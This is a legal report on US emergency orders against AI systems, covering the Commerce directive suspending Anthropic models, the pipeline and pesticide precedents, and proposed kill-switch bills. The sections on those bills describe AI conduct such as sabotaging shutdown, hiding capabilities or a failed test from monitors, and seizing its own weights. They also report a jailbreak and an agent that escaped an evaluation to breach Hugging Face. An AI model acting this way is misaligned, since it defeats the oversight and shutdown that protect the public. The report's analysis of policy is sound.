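# Emergency orders against AI systems and companies: imminent risk, due process and fast court review

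## What an emergency order is and who can issue one

An emergency order is a binding government command to a named party that takes effect before that party has had a full hearing. Officials use such orders to pull contaminated food from sale, close pipelines, ground aircraft and halt suspected securities fraud. The LSU Law Center's *Emergency Decisionmaking* sums up the idea as "action first, review later". A company that receives an emergency order may object, and a court may strike the order down, but the company must obey it in the meantime.

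The clearest example involving an AI system is a letter that the US Commerce Department sent to the developer Anthropic, which received it at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026. The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. The bar covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the legal scholar Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

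### Rules, orders and the ordinary procedure

Federal agencies bind people mainly through rules and orders. A rule governs a whole class of people in the future, while an order settles the position of particular parties. An agency makes a rule when it requires every AI developer to report accidents, and it issues an order when it tells one developer to withdraw a model. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets default procedures for federal agencies and lets courts review what they do. The APA, as reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, defines an order as an agency's "final disposition" in any matter, including licensing, other than rulemaking.

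Two Denver tax cases, compared in *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021), show why the distinction matters. In 1908, the Supreme Court held that residents of one district who faced a particular tax assessment had a right to an oral hearing. In 1915, it held that nobody had such a right when state boards raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city. The government owes a hearing to the few people it singles out on individual grounds. A company that receives an emergency order is in that position, but the order postpones its hearing.

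The fullest version of the ordinary procedure is formal adjudication, which resembles a trial inside the agency. As Harrington and Sheffner describe it, the agency first sends the company a notice giving the time and place of the hearing, the legal authority for it, and the facts and law in dispute. The administrative law judge who presides works for the agency, but the agency's prosecutors may not supervise the judge, and the agency cannot dismiss the judge at will. Each side presents documents and witnesses and may cross-examine the other side's witnesses. The judge decides based only on the filings, exhibits and transcript, and issues written findings and conclusions. That decision becomes the agency's own unless a party appeals within the agency or the agency takes the case up itself.

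Most agency orders come from informal adjudication, which can be anything from a near-trial to a short exchange of letters. The main constitutional minimum it must meet is due process. No single statute sets a timetable for all these proceedings, and agencies differ enormously, so the lengths below are rough.

| Stage | Ordinary order | Rough length | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and proposal | Staff collect evidence and draft the charges | Weeks to years | Hours to weeks |
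| Notice | The company learns the charges and prepares an answer | Weeks to months | Arrives with the order |
| Hearing and decision | Both sides present evidence; the judge writes findings | Months, often more than a year | Comes after the order takes effect, often only if the company asks |
| Appeal inside the agency | Senior officials review the decision | Months | Shortened, or absent |
| Court review | A court tests whether the order is lawful | Months to years | The same, often with an early request to suspend the order |

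Companies may have little time to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) cites one statute that allows 10 days and another that allows 90. Where Congress has set no special deadline, the limit is six years.

### The courts and their vocabulary

A challenge to a federal order normally starts in a district court, a trial court where one judge presides and can hear witnesses. Appeals courts sit above the district courts, usually in panels of three judges, and take no new testimony. For certain agencies, Congress has sent challengers directly to an appeals court, so a company's lawyers have to check the statute before filing. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), they also need a "final agency action", which roughly means that the agency has finished deciding and that its decision has legal consequences.

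In either court, the judges normally work from the administrative record, which is the documents and reasons the agency had before it when it acted. That record may run to thousands of pages after a formal hearing, but for an emergency order it contains only what officials had gathered by the day they signed. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem. The government may have more on file than it showed the company, but an order based on unrecorded conversations is hard to defend in court.

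Stays and injunctions are two kinds of interim court ruling that are easy to confuse. A stay suspends an agency's order while the court decides whether the order is lawful, a question known as the merits. An injunction is the court's own command to a party to do or stop doing something, and the shortest kind is a temporary restraining order. A company seeking relief from an emergency order typically asks for a stay, while a government that has no power to issue such an order itself asks a court for an injunction. The two overlap because a court can also issue an injunction that bars officials from enforcing an order.

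### What the emergency version moves and what it drops

A 2016 pipeline regulation shows how much procedure an agency can keep in an emergency. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, could already order a single operator to correct a hazard, without a prior hearing if the case was urgent. But it could not issue such an order to several operators at once, for instance after discovering a flaw in pipe that many of them had bought. Congress gave it that power in 2016, and PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* sets out the procedure.

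PHMSA may skip prior notice and a hearing only if it finds an imminent hazard. There must be a substantial likelihood that death, serious illness, severe injury or substantial endangerment to health, property or the environment may occur before a formal proceeding could reasonably be expected to finish. Imminence therefore depends on how long the ordinary procedure takes. If a full hearing would take nine months, PHMSA has to consider harm that could occur within those nine months, but harm that would occur only in the third year does not count. Under this definition, more hazards qualify when an agency's ordinary procedure is slower.

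PHMSA must issue the order in writing, describe the condition that causes the hazard, name those bound by the order, list the restrictions and state how to seek relief. It must also explain why its other powers would not be enough and how it has limited the order to the hazard. Before issuing the order, it must weigh the effects on public safety, on the economy or national security, and on continuity of service to customers. A company that objects is heard after the order is issued, by filing a petition that the agency has 30 days to decide. If the agency misses that deadline, the order lapses unless the head of PHMSA finds in writing that the imminent hazard still exists.

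The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic came with much less procedural protection. Anthropic said that it contained no specific details of the national security concern. PHMSA has to publish its emergency orders, but this letter was confidential, and the public could read it only when Bloomberg published it on June 16, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). By statute, the APA's main sections on procedure and court review do not apply to functions exercised under the 2018 export control statute, apart from two listed exceptions. Constitutional claims aside, that pushes challengers towards *ultra vires* review, which the Congressional Research Service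 describes as strictly limited to cases in which an agency has gone entirely beyond its delegated powers and against a specific statutory prohibition.

### Who can issue one

An agency needs statutory authority to issue an order before hearing from the affected party, and Congress has generally granted that authority agency by agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can issue temporary cease-and-desist orders without prior notice or a hearing under a rule in the eCFR's *Temporary cease-and-desist orders*. State law can be broader. One state's statute, which appears in PocketLaw's *Emergency adjudicative proceedings*, lets any agency it covers issue an emergency order when the facts show an immediate and significant danger to public health, safety or welfare. The agency may order only what is needed to avert the danger and must promptly give brief written reasons. For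 AI, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

### Three routes to a fast stop

A government that wants an AI system stopped quickly can issue an order that binds at once, ask a judge for an injunction, or persuade the company to stop voluntarily. The practical difference is that the government must go to court to get an injunction, the company must go to court to contest an order, and neither has to if the company stops voluntarily.

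When an agency issues its own order, that burden falls on the company, and the order stays in force while the company prepares its case. In June, Commerce used an order of this kind, an "is-informed" letter, which tells one firm that certain transactions now need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. The burden can also fall on people the order doesn't name. Anthropic complied with the directive, but a customer, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the customer asked the court to set the directive aside, arguing in part that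 Commerce had exceeded its authority.

An agency without such a power has to persuade a judge first, as does an attorney general who sues under a general statute, and the product stays on the market until the government wins. Until 2005, Department of Transportation officials who found a threat from dangerous cargo had to enlist the Justice Department to file suit and seek a restraining order. According to PHMSA, a court could rarely act before the shipment had arrived. A truck's journey may last a day, but an AI model that a company serves from its own computers stays on offer for months. Court delay matters less for such a model, since a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within days. The delay is as serious as it was for cargo when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Once others have downloaded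 the weights, an injunction against the developer comes too late.

The last route involves no court, because the company agrees to stop, knowing what officials could do if it refused. Officials tried this route first in the June episode, according to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, whose account Rozenshtein relays. He says a trusted partner of both sides had shown the government a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and the order came only after Anthropic refused. Two weeks later another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. Nobody has shown that officials threatened that company, but it had just seen the order against Anthropic, its competitor.

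Agreement is quick, and the engineers who know the system can shape the restriction. But there may be no order for a court to review and no written reasons for others to read. The administration's framework for handling new models was still unpublished in October 2026, as Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

### The two errors

Emergency powers exist because officials can stop something safe or fail to stop something dangerous, and no procedure removes both risks. Holding a hearing before acting makes the first mistake less likely, while acting before the hearing reduces the risk of the second.

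A railroad case shows the risk of acting in haste. The Interstate Commerce Commission, then the federal railroad regulator, had statutory power to act "at once" in an emergency, with or without notice or a hearing. On May 8, 1973, it used that power to bar railcars of lumber from waiting more than five days at transfer points for a buyer. A district court threw the order out on October 18, more than five months later. By the time the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1975, the Commission had suspended the order. An opinion in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Oregon Pacific Industries, Inc.* warned that summary action may impose hardships that fuller consideration would have shown to be unnecessary. It also made a point that agencies tend to overlook, which is that ordinary procedure protects the agency too, by bringing it the information it needs to decide well.

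In June 2026 each side accused the other of one of these errors. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, which would make it dangerous to leave Fable online. Anthropic answered that the technique had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find, and that this was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Commerce eased the restrictions for some users of Mythos on June 26 and later withdrew them altogether. The withdrawal does not settle who was right. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the risks "now presented" by the models. That wording is consistent with either a false alarm or a real danger that the company had since reduced.

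Officials who want to stop an AI system by emergency order therefore have several jobs to do, roughly in sequence, and a company that contests the order can attack any of them:

1. Find a legal power that reaches the system.
2. Show that serious harm is likely before ordinary procedure could prevent it.
3. Gather evidence that will stand up later.
4. Choose a measure that fits the danger.
5. Give the company whatever notice and hearing the law requires, before or after the order takes effect.
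6. Defend the order in court, first against a request to suspend it and then on the merits.
7. Lift or replace the order when the emergency is over.

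## Finding a legal power that reaches an AI system

No US statute gives officials a general power to switch off an AI system. An agency that wants to stop one has to rely on a law Congress wrote for another purpose, so its lawyers must find a feature of the system that such a law covers. For example, the system may be part of a regulated product, or foreigners may be able to use it.

### Laws written for something else

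Sector laws cover AI as part of a product. Software that steers a car counts as part of the car, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall, but only after hearing the manufacturer. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to go to federal court when it considers a household product imminently hazardous. The Food and Drug Administration is the only one of the three that can issue an emergency order in the strict sense. If it finds a reasonable probability that a medical device would cause serious harm or death, it must order distribution to stop immediately and offer an informal hearing within ten days.

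Each of these agencies can act against a model only in the products it regulates. If the same model runs in a diagnostic device and a public chatbot, the FDA can halt the device, but it can act against the chatbot only if the maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. A general assistant that people happen to ask about their symptoms normally does not meet that test. Consumer product law has a similar gap because it covers "articles", and lawyers disagree about whether software sold on its own is one.

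More general laws cover more AI systems but are poorly suited to them. The Federal Trade Commission can ask a judge for an injunction against a company that deceives or unfairly injures consumers, but it must prove that conduct as well as the danger. The president can block transactions in a declared national emergency only if the threat comes substantially from abroad. The Pentagon can refuse to buy a company's models, but other customers can still use them.

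That left export control, the power Commerce used against Anthropic in June 2026. Just Security explains that an is-informed letter depends on a finding that the activity may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The reported worry about Fable was a jailbreak that could be used for hacking, so it is debatable whether that finding applies. The larger problem is that export law restricts foreigners. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, but a company that could would have kept serving every American, including any who meant to misuse the model.

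The Institute for Law & AI took no side on whether the June order was wise. It objected that officials, caught by surprise, had improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and had given the company no due process. It wanted legislation as soon as possible. Just Security expected more private, one-off letters unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules.

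### What the state frontier laws allow

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and that fine those that don't. None of these laws lets an official order a model to be shut down.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act sets an ordinary deadline of 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable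 risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban from the final law.

When the law firm Akerman analysed Illinois's SB 315 in June 2026, the bill had passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 and was waiting for the governor's signature. By July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill listed it among state statutes. SB 315 covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, they must hire independent auditors every year. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the deadline is 24 hours and the developer must also tell any police or public safety agency with jurisdiction.

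An "imminent risk" under the California and Illinois laws only shortens a reporting deadline. An official who receives the 24-hour report learns of the danger sooner but gains no power to act on it. Akerman describes the Illinois law as deliberately modest, drafted to avoid the constitutional and political fights that had undone a more ambitious Colorado statute.

One indirect way to stop an AI system is to fine its developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework, which Illinois and California can do. If a company has written that it will withdraw a model that crosses a certain danger threshold, leaving the model online becomes a violation. But the company sets the threshold, and a $1 million fine is small for a developer of this size. Some states also have general emergency procedures for their agencies, but an agency still needs jurisdiction over the activity it wants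 to stop. States have that jurisdiction over driverless cars, which need permits, but they do not license chatbots.

### The AI Kill Switch Act: who is covered

Rep. Ted Lieu's office cited the June episode as a reason for new legislation, complaining that Commerce had to "awkwardly" use an export law. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on July 23 as H.R. 9917. The bill is not law, and it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

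The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue orders through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An AI system is "covered technology" if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

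The revenue test is hard to apply to new models, because a model released this spring earned nothing last year. On a narrow reading, the company is covered only for the system that brought in the $500 million, and its newest and most capable model is not covered until a full calendar year of sales has passed. On a wider reading, a company that qualifies through any one system is covered for every system above the compute threshold. The wider reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the words "such technology" in the revenue clause favour the narrow one. The Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after, and could settle the question then, but a company that received an order before the rule came out would certainly raise it.

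Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report covered incidents within 15 days of learning of them, which is a long time for an emergency statute. California's deadline is 24 hours when life is at risk.

### Four kinds of incident

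The Secretary may issue an order on determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
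4. A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The examples include changing its own safety restrictions without authorization and gaining access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

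Because the order clause says "has occurred", an imminent risk, however well documented, does not trigger the power. Under the clause on technical capability, the Secretary must consider a graduated framework that applies on evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident, but that clause concerns what companies must be able to do, and the order clause does not repeat the phrase. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a supporter whom Lieu's office quotes, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm, but the order clause is narrower than that.

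The gap is small when the AI system itself misbehaves, because sabotage, concealment and loss of control count as incidents before anyone is hurt, but it is wide when people misuse the system. If a customer gets a model to help design a pathogen, for example, there is no covered incident until ten people have died or the damage has reached $100 million, unless the Secretary can describe the model as pursuing an unintended goal or hiding something. The power also doesn't cover a foreign intelligence service stealing a model's weights, although it does cover a model obtaining its own.

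The June order against Anthropic falls into this gap. It rested on a jailbreak, and nobody had reported a resulting injury or a model out of control. Lieu's office presented the bill as addressing that episode, but a Secretary using it in the same circumstances would have struggled to identify the incident it requires.

The definition of the third kind of incident has the opposite fault, because it sets no minimum for what the system conceals or how much it matters. Read literally, it covers a coding agent that hides a failed software test from a monitoring program, which leaves the agent's developer open to a shutdown order. The developer's protection is the requirement that any order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

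### Proportionality and what the order must contain

The risk doesn't have to be immediate for an order to be issued, but its immediacy limits what the order can require. For the coding agent, fixing the monitoring or suspending a few accounts might be proportionate, but a full shutdown would not be. Under the clause, an order "may include" the four actions companies must be able to take, so it can also require milder ones. The bill's graduated framework mentions several, including slowing the system down, disabling one capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

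The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on technical capability. The bill does not require the same consideration when an order is issued, though a hospital or power company may be relying on the system at that point. Pipeline regulators, by contrast, must weigh continuity of service before they issue an emergency order.

Other omissions would hurt a company more. The bill does not require the Secretary to give it written reasons. Congress must receive a report on the determination and the actions ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for it. The order has no expiry date, and there is no test for when the Secretary must lift it. As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the system's weights and operating data, notify users and operators, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance by audit, inspection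 or other forensic review.

### Forty-eight hours, five days, sixty days

Under the Kill Switch version, a company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide. Silence counts as refusal, whereas under the pipeline rule it normally ends the order. The company at least knows the outcome within a week of the order.

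Forty-eight hours is very little time to write a technical rebuttal to an order that may contain no reasons. Requesting reconsideration can also delay court review, because the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), which would hear challenges, normally dismisses a case as premature if the same company still has a reconsideration request pending at the agency. The bill does not require companies to seek reconsideration before going to court, so a company confident of its legal case might do better to skip that step and file suit on the first day. A company that believes the department has misunderstood its system has more reason to ask for reconsideration.

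The company has 60 days from the order to petition the D.C. Circuit. The bill sets no standard of review and no deadline for a ruling. Courts would probably apply the usual arbitrary-and-capricious test, asking whether the department considered the relevant facts and rationally explained its choice. The missing deadline is more serious because the order has no end date. If the court took ten months to rule, a system could stay off for that long based on a determination that no outsider had examined. The company could ask the court for a stay, but the bill contains no guidance on when to grant one. The bill also does not require the department to assemble a record before it acts, although the judges would have little else to review.

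Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, against $2 million a day for other violations. The Secretary can impose either penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but the company must shut down before it gets that hearing. A system at the $500 million revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, and the maximum fine is roughly 15 times that. A system that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, so its owner could in theory pay the fine and still make money. The Secretary can also refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a district court for an injunction.

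The clause on technical defects could undo much of this. A "technical defect" that results in a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The clause applies to the whole section, including emergency orders, so a company whose shutdown mechanism failed could claim 30 days to fix it while the system kept running. A sentence exempting emergency orders would fix this and keep the grace period for late reports, where it is reasonable.

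### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

On July 21, 2026, two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the agent went rogue during a security test and compromised the company's infrastructure. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Lieu's office cited the breach as another reason for the bill.

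Yet OpenAI said the breach began during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced exploitation, or hacking. Broadband Breakfast points to this as a difficulty because covered incidents must occur outside structured testing, and the test used a model that OpenAI had not released.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that the exclusion applies. An internal evaluation is structured testing on any ordinary reading. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require a controlled environment for it. The exclusion also has a sensible purpose, since developers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and they would test less if every alarming result exposed them to a shutdown order.

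The government would reply that the test covered only what happened inside the sandbox, the sealed computing environment in which testers run a risky system. Hugging Face was not a participant, and its servers were not a controlled environment for OpenAI's purposes, so whatever the agent did there happened outside the test, even though the test had started it. This is the better reading. If an incident stayed exempt because it began as a test, a developer could release an agent onto the internet, call it an evaluation, and stay exempt whatever damage followed. Still, a department that relied on this reading would be asking judges to choose between two plausible meanings of "outside". The bill could remove the doubt by stating, for example, that conduct affecting the systems of anyone who has not agreed to take part is never structured testing.

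The text on Lieu's website has a July 13 drafting stamp, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may be why the exclusion fits the breach poorly.

Even if the exclusion did not apply, the Secretary would still have to identify one of the four kinds of incident. No published figure for the damage is near $100 million. Loss of control is the natural candidate, but OpenAI could answer that the evaluation told the agent to hack, so it pursued the intended goal against an unintended target. The government has a stronger argument based on the escape itself, because altering safety restrictions without authorization is one of the bill's examples. The bill may also not cover the model because it was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast treats the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, but strictly that condition is part of the definition of the company, and OpenAI might meet it through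 its other products. The dispute over the revenue clause also matters here, and OpenAI wins on the narrow reading.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

A rival U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), covers emergencies in far more detail. Its sponsors are Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Most of the bill concerns safety plans, audits and reports, but one section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

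| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| Scale of harm | No minimum for sabotage, concealment or loss of control; otherwise 10 deaths or $100 million | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
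| Models used only inside the company | Unclear | Covered |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable |
| Objection to the agency | Within 48 hours; decision in 5 days | Within 10 days; hearing and decision in 30 days |
| Court | D.C. Circuit, petition within 60 days | Federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order |
| Maximum civil penalty for disobedience | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

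The FRONTIER Act gives companies several protections that the Kill Switch Act lacks. The Secretary can start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, but must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger leaves no time. At the hearing, the department must hand over all the information it relied on, and it bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them or the risk has passed.

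The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the scale shown in the table. A risk can be present today even if the harm would come in five years. On that reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the required size of the harm is what limits the power. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the provisions with real force, including the emergency power, apply only at the catastrophic threshold. The bill covers internal use and lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the relevant conduct. In the case of the Hugging Face breach, Commerce could act even if the breach itself did not cause $1 billion in damage, but it would have to show that the next one plausibly could.

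The extra procedure also delays court review. Until the Secretary issues a final order, no court may review or suspend a provisional order, except on a claim that the statute or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. A company could therefore be shut down for up to 45 days with no court able to assess the evidence. If Commerce let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a court might never assess it. The bill does bar the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts. After a final order, the district court must set a schedule within ten days of the company's suit and apply the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. Appeals go to the D.C. Circuit on an expedited basis.

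Another clause is meant to prevent the kind of improvisation seen in June. It would make the section it appears in the only means by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the company could sue immediately. But whether the clause applies depends on the reason the government gives. An official who described the danger as serious but not catastrophic could argue that the clause does not apply and go back to export controls. The company would then have fewer safeguards than if the danger had been greater.

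### Other bills and their prospects

Other federal proposals would do little for an official who needs to stop a particular system this week. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced development. Because the ban would already make the conduct illegal, the dispute would be over whether a system falls within the prohibited class, and proof of imminent harm would matter less. A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would have the Energy Department test advanced models for loss of control and "scheming behavior". Those tests could supply evidence for an emergency order under another law.

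None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants the Kill Switch Act passed in the session after the November election. The FRONTIER Act is disputed because, as introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan released a revised outline on November 19 that would keep state laws that are more protective, but that no bill text had followed. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced.

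## Showing that the danger is imminent

After identifying a legal power to act, an official must make the finding it requires, which under most emergency statutes is that the danger is "imminent". Several American statutes, like the pipeline rule, measure imminence against the time ordinary procedure would take. A danger can therefore be legally imminent when it is two years away, although in everyday English the word means minutes or days.

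### Six definitions

No federal law in force defines imminence for AI systems, so officials and judges would look to definitions written for other hazards. The Mine Act covers mines, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) covers pesticides, and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) covers waste. The Occupational Safety and Health Act and the Consumer Product Safety Act cover workplaces and household products. The newest definition, from 2016, applies to companies, doctors and pharmacies that handle controlled drugs. Ashley (2017) quoted it to a Senate committee on behalf of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) in *Statement of Demetra Ashley*.

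| Law | Likelihood | Harm | Timing | Who can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Act | "could reasonably be expected to cause" | "death or serious physical harm" | before the condition or practice "can be abated" | A mine inspector |
| FIFRA | "would be likely to result in" | "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", or an unreasonable hazard to a protected species | "during the time required for cancellation proceeding" | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
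| RCRA, citizen suits | "may present" | "substantial endangerment to health or the environment" | "imminent", not defined further | A court |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | "could reasonably be expected to cause" | "death or serious physical harm" | "immediately or before the imminence of such danger can be eliminated" by ordinary enforcement | A court |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | "unreasonable risk" | "death, serious illness, or severe personal injury" | "imminent", not defined further | A court |
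| 2016 drug law | "substantial likelihood" | "death, serious bodily harm, or abuse of a controlled substance" | "immediate threat" without an immediate suspension | DEA |

Timing is the most important part of these definitions. The Mine Act covers harm expected before the problem can be fixed, while FIFRA, the pesticide law, covers harm expected before the legal case can be finished. Suppose that a developer could repair a flaw in its model's safeguards in three days but refuses to, and that a full hearing would take a year. An official would have to expect harm within about three days under the Mine Act's definition, but could count harm over the whole year under FIFRA's.

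The definitions also differ on cost. FIFRA counts people as part of the "environment", and the U.S. Code (2008) defines an "unreasonable" effect on it by reference to the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the pesticide. The EPA therefore has to consider what farmers would lose. The Mine Act definition leaves cost out, and an inspector who finds an imminent danger must clear the area no matter how much coal production the company loses.

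### A clock as long as the ordinary procedure

The time frame for pesticides comes from a dispute over two insecticides, aldrin and dieldrin. In December 1970 the Environmental Defense Fund, a non-profit group, asked the EPA to suspend both immediately and to cancel their registrations eventually. The EPA began cancellation in March 1971 but left the products on sale in the meantime. It reasoned that use was falling, that the evidence of danger was mainly "theoretical", and that farmers mostly put the products into the ground, where they would not spread far. The group sued over the refusal to suspend.

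In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1972), the D.C. Circuit first estimated how long a cancellation proceeding would take. An advisory committee could take 120 days, the agency another 90 to decide, and the manufacturer 60 to object. A public hearing would follow, and the agency would then have 90 more days. The judges expected the process to last more than a year, and a court might delay cancellation further during an appeal. They warned against limiting an imminent hazard to "a concept of crisis". It was enough to show a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced during the year or two" that the proceedings would realistically take. Five months later, Congress rewrote the statute and included the length of the cancellation proceeding in the definition of an imminent hazard.

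An agency that relies on a long time frame to show that a hazard is imminent will struggle to argue that it could not wait to hear from the company. The court compared a pesticide suspension to a preliminary injunction, which a judge grants after hearing both sides, and said that the decision was not ordinarily one for "a matter of moments, or even hours or days". If the feared harm is a year away, officials have time to give the company a week's notice and read its reply.

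The court was lenient about proof. It treated the decision as a preliminary assessment of evidence and probabilities, so the agency needed respectable scientific support but not scientific agreement. Here that leniency protected a refusal to act, and the same reasoning would protect a decision to suspend. The EPA still lost, because it had said it would weigh benefits against harm but then listed the insecticides' uses without explaining their benefits or whether farmers had alternatives. The court sent the matter back for a fuller explanation and left the products on sale. The EPA later suspended both, and the court upheld the suspension, as ELR's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1975) records.

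### The threat must exist now

RCRA's definition does not say how soon the harm must come, so the courts had to decide. In 1988 the owner of a Kentucky Fried Chicken restaurant in Los Angeles found petroleum in the soil during building work. The county ordered a cleanup, which cost $211,000. Three years later the owner sued the land's previous owners to recover that cost, arguing that the soil had been an imminent danger before the cleanup.

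The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Meghrig v. KFC Western, Inc.* (1996). The justices read the present tense in "may present" strictly, so the statute doesn't cover waste that no longer threatens anyone. They wrote that a danger is imminent only if it "threaten[s] to occur immediately", a definition they took from a 1934 dictionary. But they also agreed with an appeals court that the threat must be present now "although the impact of the threat may not be felt until later". Under this reading, a drum leaking above a drinking-water well is an imminent danger today even if nobody falls ill for ten years.

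The word "may" also lowers the required certainty. In a Maine case, environmental groups sued over mercury downriver from a chemical plant. They acknowledged that a cleanup might prove unnecessary or infeasible, and mainly wanted the company to pay for an independent scientific study of the danger. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld an order for such a study.

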